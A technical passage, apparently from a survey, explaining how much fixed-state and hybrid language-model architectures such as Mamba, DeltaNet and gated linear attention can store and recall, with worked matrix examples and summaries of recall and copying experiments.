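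A hybrid whose attention layers all have fixed windows is still a fixed-state model. Zhou gives Griffin and Samba as examples. Both can retrieve recent tokens exactly, but they keep information about older tokens only in the recurrent layers or in what the attention layers have carried forward from earlier windows.

Several of the best-known "linear" models are hybrids with global attention. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has one full-attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers, according to *PrefixChain* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of global attention. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that its successor, K3.1 Pro, replaced those 24 with sparse attention, which reads only some of the stored entries at each step. This saves computation, but the model must still keep every entry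 that a later query might select, so the state still grows. Zhou mistakenly lists an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi Linear, among the fixed-state architectures, although it also contains full-attention layers.

The KV cache grows much more slowly in hybrids. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that the cache for a million tokens takes 305 GiB in Llama-3.1-70B, which has attention in every layer, and 1.9 GiB in Jet-Nemotron-2B, a much smaller hybrid. Jet-Nemotron-2B's cache still doubles when the length of the text doubles.

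A model that deletes cache entries can also have either a growing or a fixed state. A cache that keeps a tenth of all tokens still grows with the text, while one with a fixed maximum size is a fixed state. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) lists a version of Llama 3 with its cache pruned tenfold at 4 KB per token, and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid at 28 MB plus 5 KB per token. The pruned transformer uses less memory than the hybrid at every length, but both states grow with the text.

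### Recent models

*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the recurrent state in three hybrids, including the convolution history. The matrices take 32 bits per number and the history takes 16. To make the models comparable, the last column below converts the paper's totals into random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. A larger vocabulary would lower these figures, because each token would contain more bits.

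| Model | Fixed-state layers | Matrices per layer | Global attention layers | Recurrent state | Ceiling for the recurrent state alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 24 | 30 of 96 × 192 | 8 | 54.7 MB | 29 million tokens |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 | 32 of 128 × 128 | 8 | 51.5 MB | 28 million tokens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 48 of 128 × 128 | 16 | 153.9 MB | 82 million tokens |

The ceilings do not apply to the complete models, because all three have global attention. In Qwen3.6-27B, the attention layers add 65,536 bytes per token to the KV cache at 16-bit precision, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). At that rate, the cache exceeds the recurrent state in size after 2,349 tokens.

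The number of bits per entry depends on the software as well as the model. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, counts the same 12.6 million matrix entries in Qwen3.5-4B but stores them at 16 bits, which roughly halves the maximum number of bits the state can hold. Anyone checking a claim therefore needs to know the precision at which the model ran.

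Shin also tested how much of that precision the models need by rounding the state to fewer bits after every token. In Falcon-H1, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, 4 bits per number did no measurable harm, so most of the 16 bits contributed little to that model's predictions. In Qwen3.5-4B, 4 bits raised the prediction loss by about one nat, which reduced the probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The matrices still had room for more than three million random tokens at 4 bits, so the increase came not from a lack of room but from rounding errors in numbers that the model had learned to use at higher precision.

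Another of Shin's results shows why the list must include everything. With the state stored at 8 bits per number, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.0% to 34.5%. Error feedback, which keeps the part of each number that rounding removed and adds it back at the next token, restored accuracy to 60.0%. But the model has to carry that remainder forward at full precision, so the state takes 8 + 16 = 24 bits per number, more than the original 16. Shin reports that the state and a 4-bit KV cache together use 40% of the original memory both with and without error feedback, so that figure leaves out the remainder.

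### Text that compresses

Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a state can hold more of it than of random tokens. Perplexity is the usual measure of this predictability. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as the text does. Magarshak gives 10 to 20 as typical for fluent English, which corresponds to 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token. At that rate, the 25 million bits of the worked example could hold 5.8 to 7.6 million tokens instead of 1.68 million.

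This higher range is an estimate, not a proven limit. Perplexity measures how well one model predicts the text, and a better model might need fewer bits. The proof requires a lower bound on the information in the input, which is known exactly for random tokens but not for English. Even at one bit per token, the example state would be full after 25 million tokens.

### How far the ceiling is above the tests

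A finite limit on how much a model's state can store is enough to refute a claim of perfect recall over unlimited input. But this limit is often far above the input lengths researchers test, and in those cases it cannot explain why the models fail.

Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens. At 16 bits per value, the state of one layer in their Mamba-2 model has 8.4 million bits, enough for 560,000 random tokens. Yet when they hid a number of at most a few dozen bits in ordinary text, the model retrieved it only 53.8% of the time at 2,048 tokens and 11.8% at 4,096 tokens.

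Zhou's much smaller models show the same gap. A Mamba model with 262,144 bits of state could not reliably recall two pairs, whose values contain 10 bits in total. A gated linear attention model recalled nine pairs with a state one quarter the size, which suggests that the number of bits was not what limited the Mamba model.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that trained models mostly use this room for recent text. They discarded the recurrent state of each hybrid and rebuilt an approximation from only the latest part of the input, leaving the attention caches intact. The two Qwen models kept more than 99% of their average score on two sets of long-text tests. They could therefore do without most of what their recurrent layers still held from the distant past, even though the states had room for tens of millions of tokens. This doesn't mean the recurrent layers had lost everything older,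 because the attention layers may have done most of the long-range retrieval.

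## How writing new information damages old information

A trained model often loses information long before its state runs out of bits. Most fixed-state models spread each new item over the same numbers that hold the old ones, so every write can change what the model later reads back. Some loss is unavoidable once the input contains more bits than the state can hold. The rest comes from the update rule, the way the model reads its state, or what it learned in training, and a better design could avoid at least part of it.

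### Adding a third pair to a full matrix

The two-by-two matrix from the earlier example has rows (4, 7) and (3, 5), which are the values stored under the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1). Suppose a third pair arrives, with key k₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and value v₃ = (10, 5). All three keys have length 1, but k₃ overlaps with the other two, since its dot product is 0.6 with k₁ and 0.8 with k₂.

Plain linear attention adds the product k₃v₃ᵀ, whose rows are (6, 3) and (8, 4), so the rows of the matrix become (10, 10) and (11, 9). The query k₁ now returns (10, 10) instead of (4, 7), and k₂ returns (11, 9) instead of (3, 5). The query k₃ returns 0.6 × (10, 10) + 0.8 × (11, 9) = (14.8, 13.2) instead of v₃. Each error is crosstalk, the sum of the other values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query.

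These errors come from the way the model reads the matrix, not from a lack of bits. The output is a linear function of the query, and k₃ = 0.6k₁ + 0.8k₂, so the output for k₃ always equals 0.6 times the output for k₁ plus 0.8 times the output for k₂. If the first two values come back correctly, the output for k₃ must be (4.8, 8.2), whatever update produced the matrix. The three values consist of six whole numbers between 0 and 10, which take about 21 bits, while the matrix's four 16-bit numbers provide 64. A program that packed the six numbers into those 64 bits and unpacked them on request could return all three values correctly.

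### How crosstalk grows

With n pairs in the matrix, a query with the key k_j returns

v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_j · k_i) v_i

where the sum is the crosstalk. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is zero on average, and its square averages 1/d. If the values have similar lengths and random directions, the n − 1 unwanted terms partly cancel, and their typical total, relative to the length of one value, is

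√((n − 1)/d) ≈ √(n/d).

For d = 64, this gives 0.48 with 16 pairs and 0.99 with 64 pairs. At 64 pairs, the noise is about as large as the value the model should retrieve.

This loss comes from the keys and the update rule. A 64-dimensional space can hold 64 orthogonal keys, which would produce no crosstalk. Even 64 random keys are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix returns all 64 values exactly, but the additive update does not produce that matrix. Beyond 64 pairs, no update rule can make a linear readout return every value exactly if the values are arbitrary.

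A language model can still predict the right token without recovering its exact vector, by selecting the token whose vector best matches the noisy output. Noise in 64 dimensions is unlikely to point towards any particular wrong token, so recall can remain accurate despite a lot of crosstalk.

### Recall as hashing

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how much writing new information damages old information. They trained small Mamba models on associative recall and removed components until only those needed for the task remained.

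The remaining circuit first turns each token into a vector of D numbers. A short convolution places each token's vector next to the vector of the token before it, so a value and its key are available at the same step. The model compresses the key to N numbers, multiplies it by the value and adds the product to the state. When the key appears again as a query, the model compresses it the same way, so it matches the stored key, and reading the state gives the value plus crosstalk. The model then compares this result with every token's vector and outputs the token that matches best.

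Koren and colleagues call this linear hashing, by analogy with a hash table, which uses each key to calculate where to store its value. The compression works because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, V orthogonal vectors, one per token, fit into a number of dimensions proportional to (log V)/ε², with an error of at most ε in any dot product. The vocabulary can therefore be far larger than the number of dimensions.

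Two experiments support this account. In the first, translating a trained model's state back into vocabulary terms with the model's own weights produced a table that closely matched the facts in the input. In the second, a model with only the state-space layer and a two-token convolution recalled almost perfectly, but it failed completely without the convolution because it could not link a value to the key before it.

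For N_f facts, the theory predicts that the model answers correctly with probability

p ≈ Φ( √(N D / (a N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 if the input ends with a single question and about 5/4 if it contains many. The first square root measures how far the right answer stands out from the noise, and the second is roughly the largest noise to expect among V candidates.

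With D = N = 64, a = 1 and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives 99.97% accuracy for 16 facts, 97% for 64 and 44% for 256. At 64 facts, the crosstalk is as large as the value itself, but only about 3% of the answers are wrong.

To keep accuracy high, the state size, N × D, must grow in proportion to N_f × log V. By Fano's inequality, every fixed-state model needs a state that grows at least this fast, so a better update rule can improve only the constant factor. That factor could still improve a lot, since Lindqvist and Orvieto measured roughly 32 numbers per pair, which at 16-bit precision is 512 bits to store a 12-bit value.

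The formula describes typical inputs. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up in proportion to N_f instead of its square root. To guarantee the right answer on every possible input, this circuit needs N × D to grow as the square of N_f × log V. A claim of perfect recall would have to meet that stricter requirement.

The prediction fitted small models well. With 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024, simplified linear models with many combinations of N and D had accuracies close to the predicted curve. These figures come from the best of several training runs, because the aim was to find what the design could do. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after the researchers roughly halved the value of a to fit the data. Depth also helped as predicted, since models with the same product of N and number of layers had about the same accuracy.

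A larger test used vocabularies of up to 50,000 and inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. Vocabulary size had 1.18 to 1.56 times the predicted effect, so recall falls faster than the formula predicts as the vocabulary grows. The formula also leaves out Mamba's gates. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, recall fell as the number of facts rose. The largest model did best, but among the smaller ones, larger models did not always recall more.

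### Decay

A decay gate multiplies the whole matrix by a factor α between 0 and 1 before each write:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Decay makes new items clearer and old ones less clear. If α is 0.5 throughout the small example, then by the time the model writes the third pair, the first value has shrunk from (4, 7) to (1, 1.75) and the second from (3, 5) to (1.5, 2.5). The query k₃ returns (11.8, 8.05), which is closer to the correct (10, 5) than the (14.8, 13.2) that addition gave. The query k₁ returns (7, 4.75), but only (1, 1.75) of that comes from the first value, and the rest is crosstalk from the third.

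Useful gates are much closer to 1. With α = 0.999, an item's strength halves about every 693 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.999). After 10,000 steps, about one part in 22,000 of it is left (0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045).

With unlimited precision, the item would never vanish completely, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If newer items keep an entry of the matrix close to 1, a 16-bit number with 11 binary digits cannot represent a contribution to that entry much smaller than 2^−11. The old item's contribution falls below that after 11 half-lives, or about 7,600 steps. With a 32-bit number that has 24 binary digits, this takes about 16,600 steps. Crosstalk will usually have obscured the item long before then.

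Rounding can also prevent decay. The bfloat16 format, common in AI hardware, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so multiplying any bfloat16 number by 0.999 and rounding gives the same number back. If software rounded the state to this format after every step, a decay factor of 0.999 would not shrink it at all. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, calculate their decay factors at 32-bit precision because small errors in them accumulate over many steps.

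Decay also limits crosstalk, however long the input is. If every step writes an item at full strength, the squared strengths of the older items add up to α²/(1 − α²), which is about 499 for α = 0.999. With random keys in 64 dimensions, crosstalk levels off at √(499/64) ≈ 2.8 times the newest value. To keep it down to 0.48, as with 16 pairs, α must be about 0.968, which gives a half-life of only 21 steps. A constant gate can't provide both long memory and low crosstalk, so recent models calculate α from each token. They can then preserve the state through unimportant text and clear it when the subject changes.

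### The delta rule

In the delta rule, S_t = S_{t−1} + β k (v − S_{t−1}ᵀ k)ᵀ, the model first reads what the matrix returns for the new key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. For any query x, this write changes the output by

β (x · k)(v − S_{t−1}ᵀ k).

If x is the key, with length 1, and β = 1, the old output S_{t−1}ᵀk cancels and the new output is exactly v. Writing to a repeated key therefore replaces its old value completely. For example, if the matrix holds the first two pairs and the model writes (8, 2) under k₁, the first row changes from (4, 7) to (8, 2), whereas addition would have made it (12, 9). The query k₂ still returns (3, 5) because its dot product with k₁ is zero.

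Writing a new pair changes the outputs for old keys that overlap with the new key. Before the model writes the third pair, the output for k₃ is (4.8, 8.2), so the correction is (10, 5) − (4.8, 8.2) = (5.2, −3.2). The write makes the output for k₃ exact, but it also changes the output for k₁ by 0.6 times the correction and the output for k₂ by 0.8 times the correction, so both old pairs are now wrong.

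The table compares the outputs after all three writes. The last row uses the gated delta rule, which applies decay and then the delta rule.

| Update | k₁ returns | k₂ returns | k₃ returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | (4, 7) | (3, 5) | (10, 5) |
| Addition | (10, 10) | (11, 9) | (14.8, 13.2) |
| Decay, α = 0.5 | (7, 4.75) | (9.5, 6.5) | (11.8, 8.05) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (7.12, 5.08) | (7.16, 2.44) | (10, 5) |
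| Gated delta rule | (5.92, 2.92) | (8.06, 4.06) | (10, 5) |

The delta rule loses old information even without a decay gate. If later keys are random and β = 1, each write removes on average 1/d of the part of an older value that its key can still retrieve. After m writes, an average fraction of (1 − 1/d)^m remains, so in 64 dimensions half the value is lost after about 44 writes. A smaller β or more nearly orthogonal keys slow the loss.

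A copying test by Lindqvist and Orvieto is consistent with this. They trained single layers to copy random tokens and compared accuracy at the start and end of the text. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay, copied recent tokens more accurately than early ones, as did Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. On average, these models copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16.

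Plain linear attention and gated linear attention with a separate gate for each row of the matrix did the reverse, with a ratio of 0.88. The update rule cannot explain this for plain linear attention, because a sum is the same in any order, so the preference must come from the keys, values and other weights that the model learned. At the same state size, all the variants recalled a similar amount in total, so the update rule mainly affected which tokens survived.

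In larger layers, DeltaNet copied 87.6% of the first eighth of the text correctly and 92.9% of the last eighth. Gated DeltaNet showed a gap of the same size, although its trained gates applied almost no decay. The delta rule is therefore more likely than decay to be the cause of this recency bias.

### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In the delta rule, the single number β sets both how much old content the model removes and how much new content it adds. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses two lists of gates instead. The erase gates b have one entry for each number in the key, and the write gates w have one for each number in the value. After decay has turned the old state into S̄, the update is

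S_t = S̄ + k (w ⊙ v − S̄ᵀ(b ⊙ k))ᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If every gate in both lists is 1, this is the full delta rule. If the erase gates are 0 and the write gates are 1, it is addition. The model can choose anything in between for each token, such as removing an old value completely while writing only part of the new one.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 performed better overall than Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, and its advantage was clearest when a long text contained several competing needles.

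The new gates control the size and content of the correction, but they do not remove crosstalk. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (Gupta, Das and Gupta, 2026) showed that a write changes the output for any query x by x · k times the expression in brackets. The output for every key that overlaps k therefore still changes in proportion to the overlap. The update also leaves unchanged any old content read by the part of a query that is orthogonal to the current key. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) notes that the model also cannot selectively erase an outdated item under one key while it writes under another.

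Gupta and colleagues trained two Gated DeltaNet-2 models with 340 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a number hidden in filler. The models found it 99.0% and 95.6% of the time at about 2,000 tokens, but only 9.4% and 6.0% of the time at 32,000. A short number takes a few dozen bits, and the matrices in these models have 2.4 million entries, so they had enough room to store it.

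In the next experiment, each write also subtracted some of the old content that the current query retrieves. With the same state size, accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose from 21.8% to 39.8% in one training run and from 21.2% to 59.8% in the other. Accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose to 15.8% and 30.2%. Replacing the query with a fixed random direction gave lower accuracy at every length beyond 2,048 tokens, so the choice of direction matters.

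How the change helps is less certain. In one of the two trained models, removing or doubling the extra correction changed accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, so that model may have benefited mainly from the correction's effect during training.

### Gates that learn to keep too little or too much

A gate can protect a memory only if training sets it correctly, and researchers have found errors in both directions.

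Lindqvist and Orvieto trained layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, then examined their gates. Every design had the same state size, with eight heads and a 128 by 128 matrix in each. The best setting for this task is to forget nothing until the copy begins. Designs with one gate per head learned this, with half-lives of more than a billion tokens in Gated DeltaNet and about 200,000 tokens in most heads of gated linear attention.

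In designs with a separate gate for each row of the matrix, nearly all rows either lost their contents almost immediately or kept most of them. In gated linear attention, 30.7% of the rows had a half-life of less than one token, as did 43.7% in Kimi Delta Attention. Nearly all the other rows kept at least 95.8% of their contents over 4,096 steps.

The lost rows account for most of the difference in accuracy. Gated linear attention with row gates had about 70% of its rows left and copied 73% as many tokens as plain linear attention. Kimi Delta Attention had 56% left and copied 54% as many tokens as DeltaNet. Turning off decay after training lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 58.4% in gated linear attention and from 48.5% to 0.4% in Kimi Delta Attention, because the other weights had adapted to the gates. These figures come from one training run per design, so the exact proportions may vary.

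In *Direct access attention*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models with equal state size. Their comparison was meant to show the advantages of their own design. With 512 pairs, linear attention answered 34% of questions correctly. A selective state-space model with the same state size did no better than chance with more than 32 pairs.

The opposite error causes state collapse, in which a recurrent model fails on texts longer than those it was trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, tested Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Within that length, all but the smallest could repeat a five-digit passkey almost perfectly. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero even when the passkey was near the end, so the models were not just losing the oldest information.

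The cause was too little forgetting. In one layer, three of the eight heads that the researchers plotted still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens, which implies a half-life of nearly two million tokens. This does little harm within the training length, but in longer texts old items keep accumulating, and crosstalk damages the memory of new tokens as well as old ones. The values in some heads also grew sharply beyond the training length, mostly in a few channels.

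Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by making the models forget more. They multiplied the decay factor by 0.9999 at every step and cut the strength of each write by a quarter. These changes reduced the breakdown on long texts without retraining, but predictions on short texts got worse.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model on 512-token sequences, early versions could retrieve passkeys from the recent part of longer texts. Further training improved retrieval within 512 tokens but worsened it beyond that length. A model learns to forget only if the training texts overfill its state, and they found that the text length needed to overfill it rises linearly with the size of the state. A larger state can therefore make the breakdown more likely if the training texts stay the same length.

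Training on longer texts fixed the problem for a model with 370 million parameters, which then retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens of text. This result is consistent with the memory limit because the passkey contains about 17 bits and the surrounding text was repetitive.

### Choosing what to write before the question is known

A model can also avoid damage by not writing. If it skips the third pair in the small example, k₁ and k₂ still return the correct values, while k₃ returns (4.8, 8.2) instead of (10, 5). This works well if the question is about one of the first two pairs, but the model has to decide when the third pair arrives, before it sees the question. If all three questions are equally likely, skipping the third pair gives a wrong answer a third of the time.

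Mamba calculates a number called Δ for each token. A high Δ makes the model write the token strongly and clear much of the old state, while a low Δ makes it mostly ignore the token. Training can teach the model to write names and numbers more strongly than filler, but no rule of this kind can predict which of 1,000 equally plausible phone numbers someone will ask for.

Putting the question first removes that difficulty, but Mamba-2 still has trouble. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two models a name, then a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. The models had to keep only ten digits, or about 33 bits. The larger one, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, has 59 million numbers in its state matrices. Yet accuracy fell steadily as the phone book got longer.

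When the researchers then put the word "target" in front of the correct entry, the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books more than doubled. The models could store the number, but they often failed to select it for storage in time.

To confirm that the gates were responsible, Yarden and colleagues ran the phone book with and without the extra word and swapped the ten digits' gate values, Δ, between the two versions. With the values from the marked version, the models did almost as well on the unmarked version as on the marked one. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the marked version to the unmarked level. Increasing Δ for the correct digits made recall almost perfect, and reducing it brought accuracy close to zero.

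The gates respond late because each layer calculates Δ only from its own vector for the current token, so a gate can't respond until that vector shows that the token matters. With the marker, this information was detectable after one or two layers. Without the marker, it took nearly ten layers to develop fully, and the gates took several more to reflect it. By then, the digits had passed through some of the layers that mattered most for storing them.

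The state had ample room for ten digits, so all of this loss comes from how the selection mechanism was designed and trained. The experiments cover only Mamba-2 and an artificial task. Yarden and colleagues suspect that Mamba-3 has the same weakness because its gates work on similar principles, but they did not test it.

### Windows

A sliding window keeps recent items separate and deletes the oldest one whole. If the window in the small example holds two pairs, adding the third removes the first. Attention with large enough queries can still return (3, 5) for k₂ and (10, 5) for k₃ almost exactly. For k₁, it returns (10, 5), because k₃ is the closest remaining key. That answer is completely wrong, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from a correct one.

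The window avoids crosstalk by using more space. Two keys and two values take up eight numbers, compared with four for the matrix. The window's losses are also easier to predict, because within one layer every item stays intact until the window moves past it, whether or not it is important.

Chen and colleagues showed how to give a matrix memory a window as well. In a model that uses only addition and decay, the state is a weighted sum of past items, so subtracting what remains of the state from r steps ago leaves exactly the last r items:

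S_window = S_t − (α_{t−r+1} × … × α_t) S_{t−r}

In the small example without decay, removing the first pair subtracts (4, 7) from the first row, which leaves the rows (6, 3) and (11, 9). The query k₃ then returns (12.4, 9) instead of (14.8, 13.2). This removes the crosstalk from the first pair but not from the second. The method requires a second copy of the state and the last r tokens, both fixed in size.

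When Chen and colleagues applied this window to Mamba-2 without retraining it, its predictions deteriorated much less beyond the training length. Unlike the weaker gates, the window did not worsen predictions on short texts.

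## How much fixed-state models recall in experiments

A fixed-state model can fail a recall test because its state is too small for the task, which only more memory can fix, or because training hasn't taught it to use the state it has, in which case the same model can improve without more memory. Experiments since 2023 support both explanations. At the lengths researchers usually test, training and design limit recall long before the number of bits in the state does, but even well-trained layers recall only in proportion to the size of their state.

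### Where attention-free models fell behind

By 2023, several attention-free models predicted text almost as well as transformers. For *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters to find the source of the remaining gap. They looked at tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again can predict "Rice". They counted such a token only if the two-token phrase occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorised a more common phrase in its weights.

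These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but explained 82% of the average gap. At about 350 million parameters, the attention-free model RWKV had a perplexity of 9.79, compared with 9.44 for attention. On recall tokens, RWKV's perplexity was 3.82 and attention's was 1.98, while on all other tokens RWKV was slightly ahead. Extra parameters did not close the gap. A 70-million-parameter attention model predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model twenty times its size. Hyena combines tokens with a filter as long as the text.

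Computing Hyena's filter directly requires all the earlier inputs, so the model has access to everything it has read and still recalls badly. Its poor recall is therefore not evidence that a fixed state is too small. Arora and colleagues blamed the filters, which are fixed after training and so adapt poorly when the distance between two mentions varies between texts. Adding an input-dependent operation to fewer than 10% of the layers was enough to outperform the transformer.

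### State size, copying and phone books

Many of the same researchers then tested the effect of state size in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They trained six designs on associative recall with up to 64 pairs and tested them with up to 256. Within each design, a larger state almost always improved recall. Recall also differed between designs at equal state size, and Mamba's was the best among the existing fixed-state models.

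The researchers also built a model called Based, which combines linear attention with windows of about 64 tokens. They trained Based, Mamba and a transformer, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens and compared the results. In the table, FDA and SWDE test how well a model extracts facts from documents.

| Model | Perplexity | FDA | SWDE | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
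| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2% | 42.0% | 47.6% |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4% | 30.8% | 46.7% |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9% | 25.9% | 46.8% |

Mamba's perplexity was only 3% higher than the transformer's, but the transformer extracted nearly six times as many facts on the FDA benchmark. The two models scored nearly the same on the common-sense questions, which are short.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In another test, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Sixty random letters contain 282 bits, which fit in nine 32-bit numbers,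 so Mamba had enough room for them but had not learned a copying method that worked on longer strings.

The order of the question and the text also mattered. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a short sequence of letters and asked what followed it in a longer string. Mamba handled strings much longer than those in training when the short sequence came first, but did poorly beyond the training length when it came last, which is the order perfect recall requires.

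They then compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers. The smallest Pythia tested, with 410 million parameters, copied ordinary text far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. It was also better at looking up numbers in phone books of 70 or more entries, although the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of similar size.

Shuffling the words of the text hurt both kinds of model, but Mamba more. The largest Mamba scored zero on shuffled strings of 300 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed state, since shuffled text is harder to compress. But they also note that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the text, and 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain at most 4,700 bits. The result could also arise because shuffling makes each next word harder to guess, so a model that remembers the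 text only faintly is less able to fill the gaps by prediction.

The difference persisted in larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested models with 8 billion parameters. A transformer and a Mamba-2 hybrid looked up phone numbers almost perfectly within their training length of about 4,000 tokens, but the models without attention did not. The hybrid stayed at 100% up to 5,500 tokens, and a version trained further on long texts succeeded beyond 128,000. The pure Mamba models also trailed the transformer when the name to look up came before the phone book, a failure that Yarden and colleagues later traced to gates that respond too late.

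### How much a single layer can store

In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how much a fixed-state layer could recall if its training concentrated on recall, which none of these experiments had done. They trained small layers on associative recall with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the count of correct answers approached 32. For plain linear attention and DeltaNet, states of 256 and 4,096 numbers gave about the same ratio of one pair per 32 numbers. Designs with decay gates learned more slowly but approached similar totals.

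Accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden limit, as Lindqvist and Orvieto presented more pairs. Crosstalk would produce this pattern. With a vocabulary of 32,768, the ratio was one pair per 36 numbers. This agrees with the dependence on state size and vocabulary that Koren and colleagues found in Mamba.

At one pair per 36 numbers, a layer with a state of 131,072 numbers should recall about 3,600 pairs. Each layer of the researchers' language models has a state of this size, which is 32 times as large as the largest in the small tests. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a layer of this size on gradually longer lists, ending with 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of these pairs (84.0%), and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

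Each value in the small tests contained 12 bits, so one pair per 32 numbers is 0.375 bits per number. That is 2.3% of the theoretical ceiling when each number is stored in 16 bits, or 1.2% when it is stored in 32. The same calculation for the large DeltaNet layer, using Fano's inequality to allow for wrong answers, gives about 2.2% and 1.1%.

The proof therefore does not explain why the large layer missed 654 pairs. If half of its 32,000-token vocabulary served as keys, a lookup table with one slot for every possible key would answer every question in the test correctly. The table would take about 224,000 bits, roughly a ninth of the layer's state at 16 bits per number.

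A linear-attention layer cannot use its state as such a table. Its eight heads have room for at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 orthogonal keys. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs, more than three times as many as it could have stored without crosstalk, which is a good result for this way of storing information.

Copying gave similar totals. Plain linear attention correctly reproduced 91.4% of 4,096 random tokens and DeltaNet 90.4%, or about 3,700 tokens each. This test was easier than normal use because the researchers supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step and froze the state while the layer produced the copy, so new writes could not damage it.

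### What ordinary training leaves unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained complete language models, with about 340 million parameters and 20 layers, on 15 billion tokens of web text. They gave a DeltaNet model and a softmax-attention model a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and measured how many tokens of the second copy each model predicted correctly. They then trained both models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and repeated the test.

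| Passage length | Stage of training | DeltaNet | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | before copy training | 56% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 tokens | before copy training | about 50% | 33% |
| 4,096 tokens | after copy training | 99.8% | 100% |

At the longer length, having already read the 4,096-token passage once barely helped DeltaNet predict it the second time. (The softmax model did badly at that length because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as any text in its training.) After copy training, the same DeltaNet architecture, with a state of the same size, made only about eight mistakes in 4,096 tokens. The state had therefore been large enough before, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it.

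DeltaNet was also more accurate than the softmax model on passages longer than those in copy training. It still got 62% right at 16,384 tokens, while the softmax model fell to 3% at 8,192. A growing memory like the softmax model's makes long recall possible, but the model can still fail to retrieve what it has stored. After more training on longer passages, DeltaNet reached 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768.

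Copy training made DeltaNet a good copier but a much worse language model, reducing its accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%. Its 99.8% copying accuracy also fell short of perfect recall. If the errors were independent, the model would copy a 4,096-token passage without a mistake about once in 3,600 attempts.

The test also supplied the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake could not lead to the next. In normal use, a model reads back its own output, and a wrong token can make it lose its place. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's needle tests, their Kimi Delta Attention model predicted 91.9% of the answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but produced a complete correct answer only 45.9% of the time when it had to rely on its own output. The two averages cover slightly different sets of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

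### Why average prediction hides the failures

Language-model training rewards good prediction averaged over all tokens, and very few tokens depend on recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto applied *Zoology*'s definition of such tokens to their web text and found that only 1.7% qualified, compared with 6.4% in *Zoology*. The shares differ partly because they used different text and split it into tokens differently.

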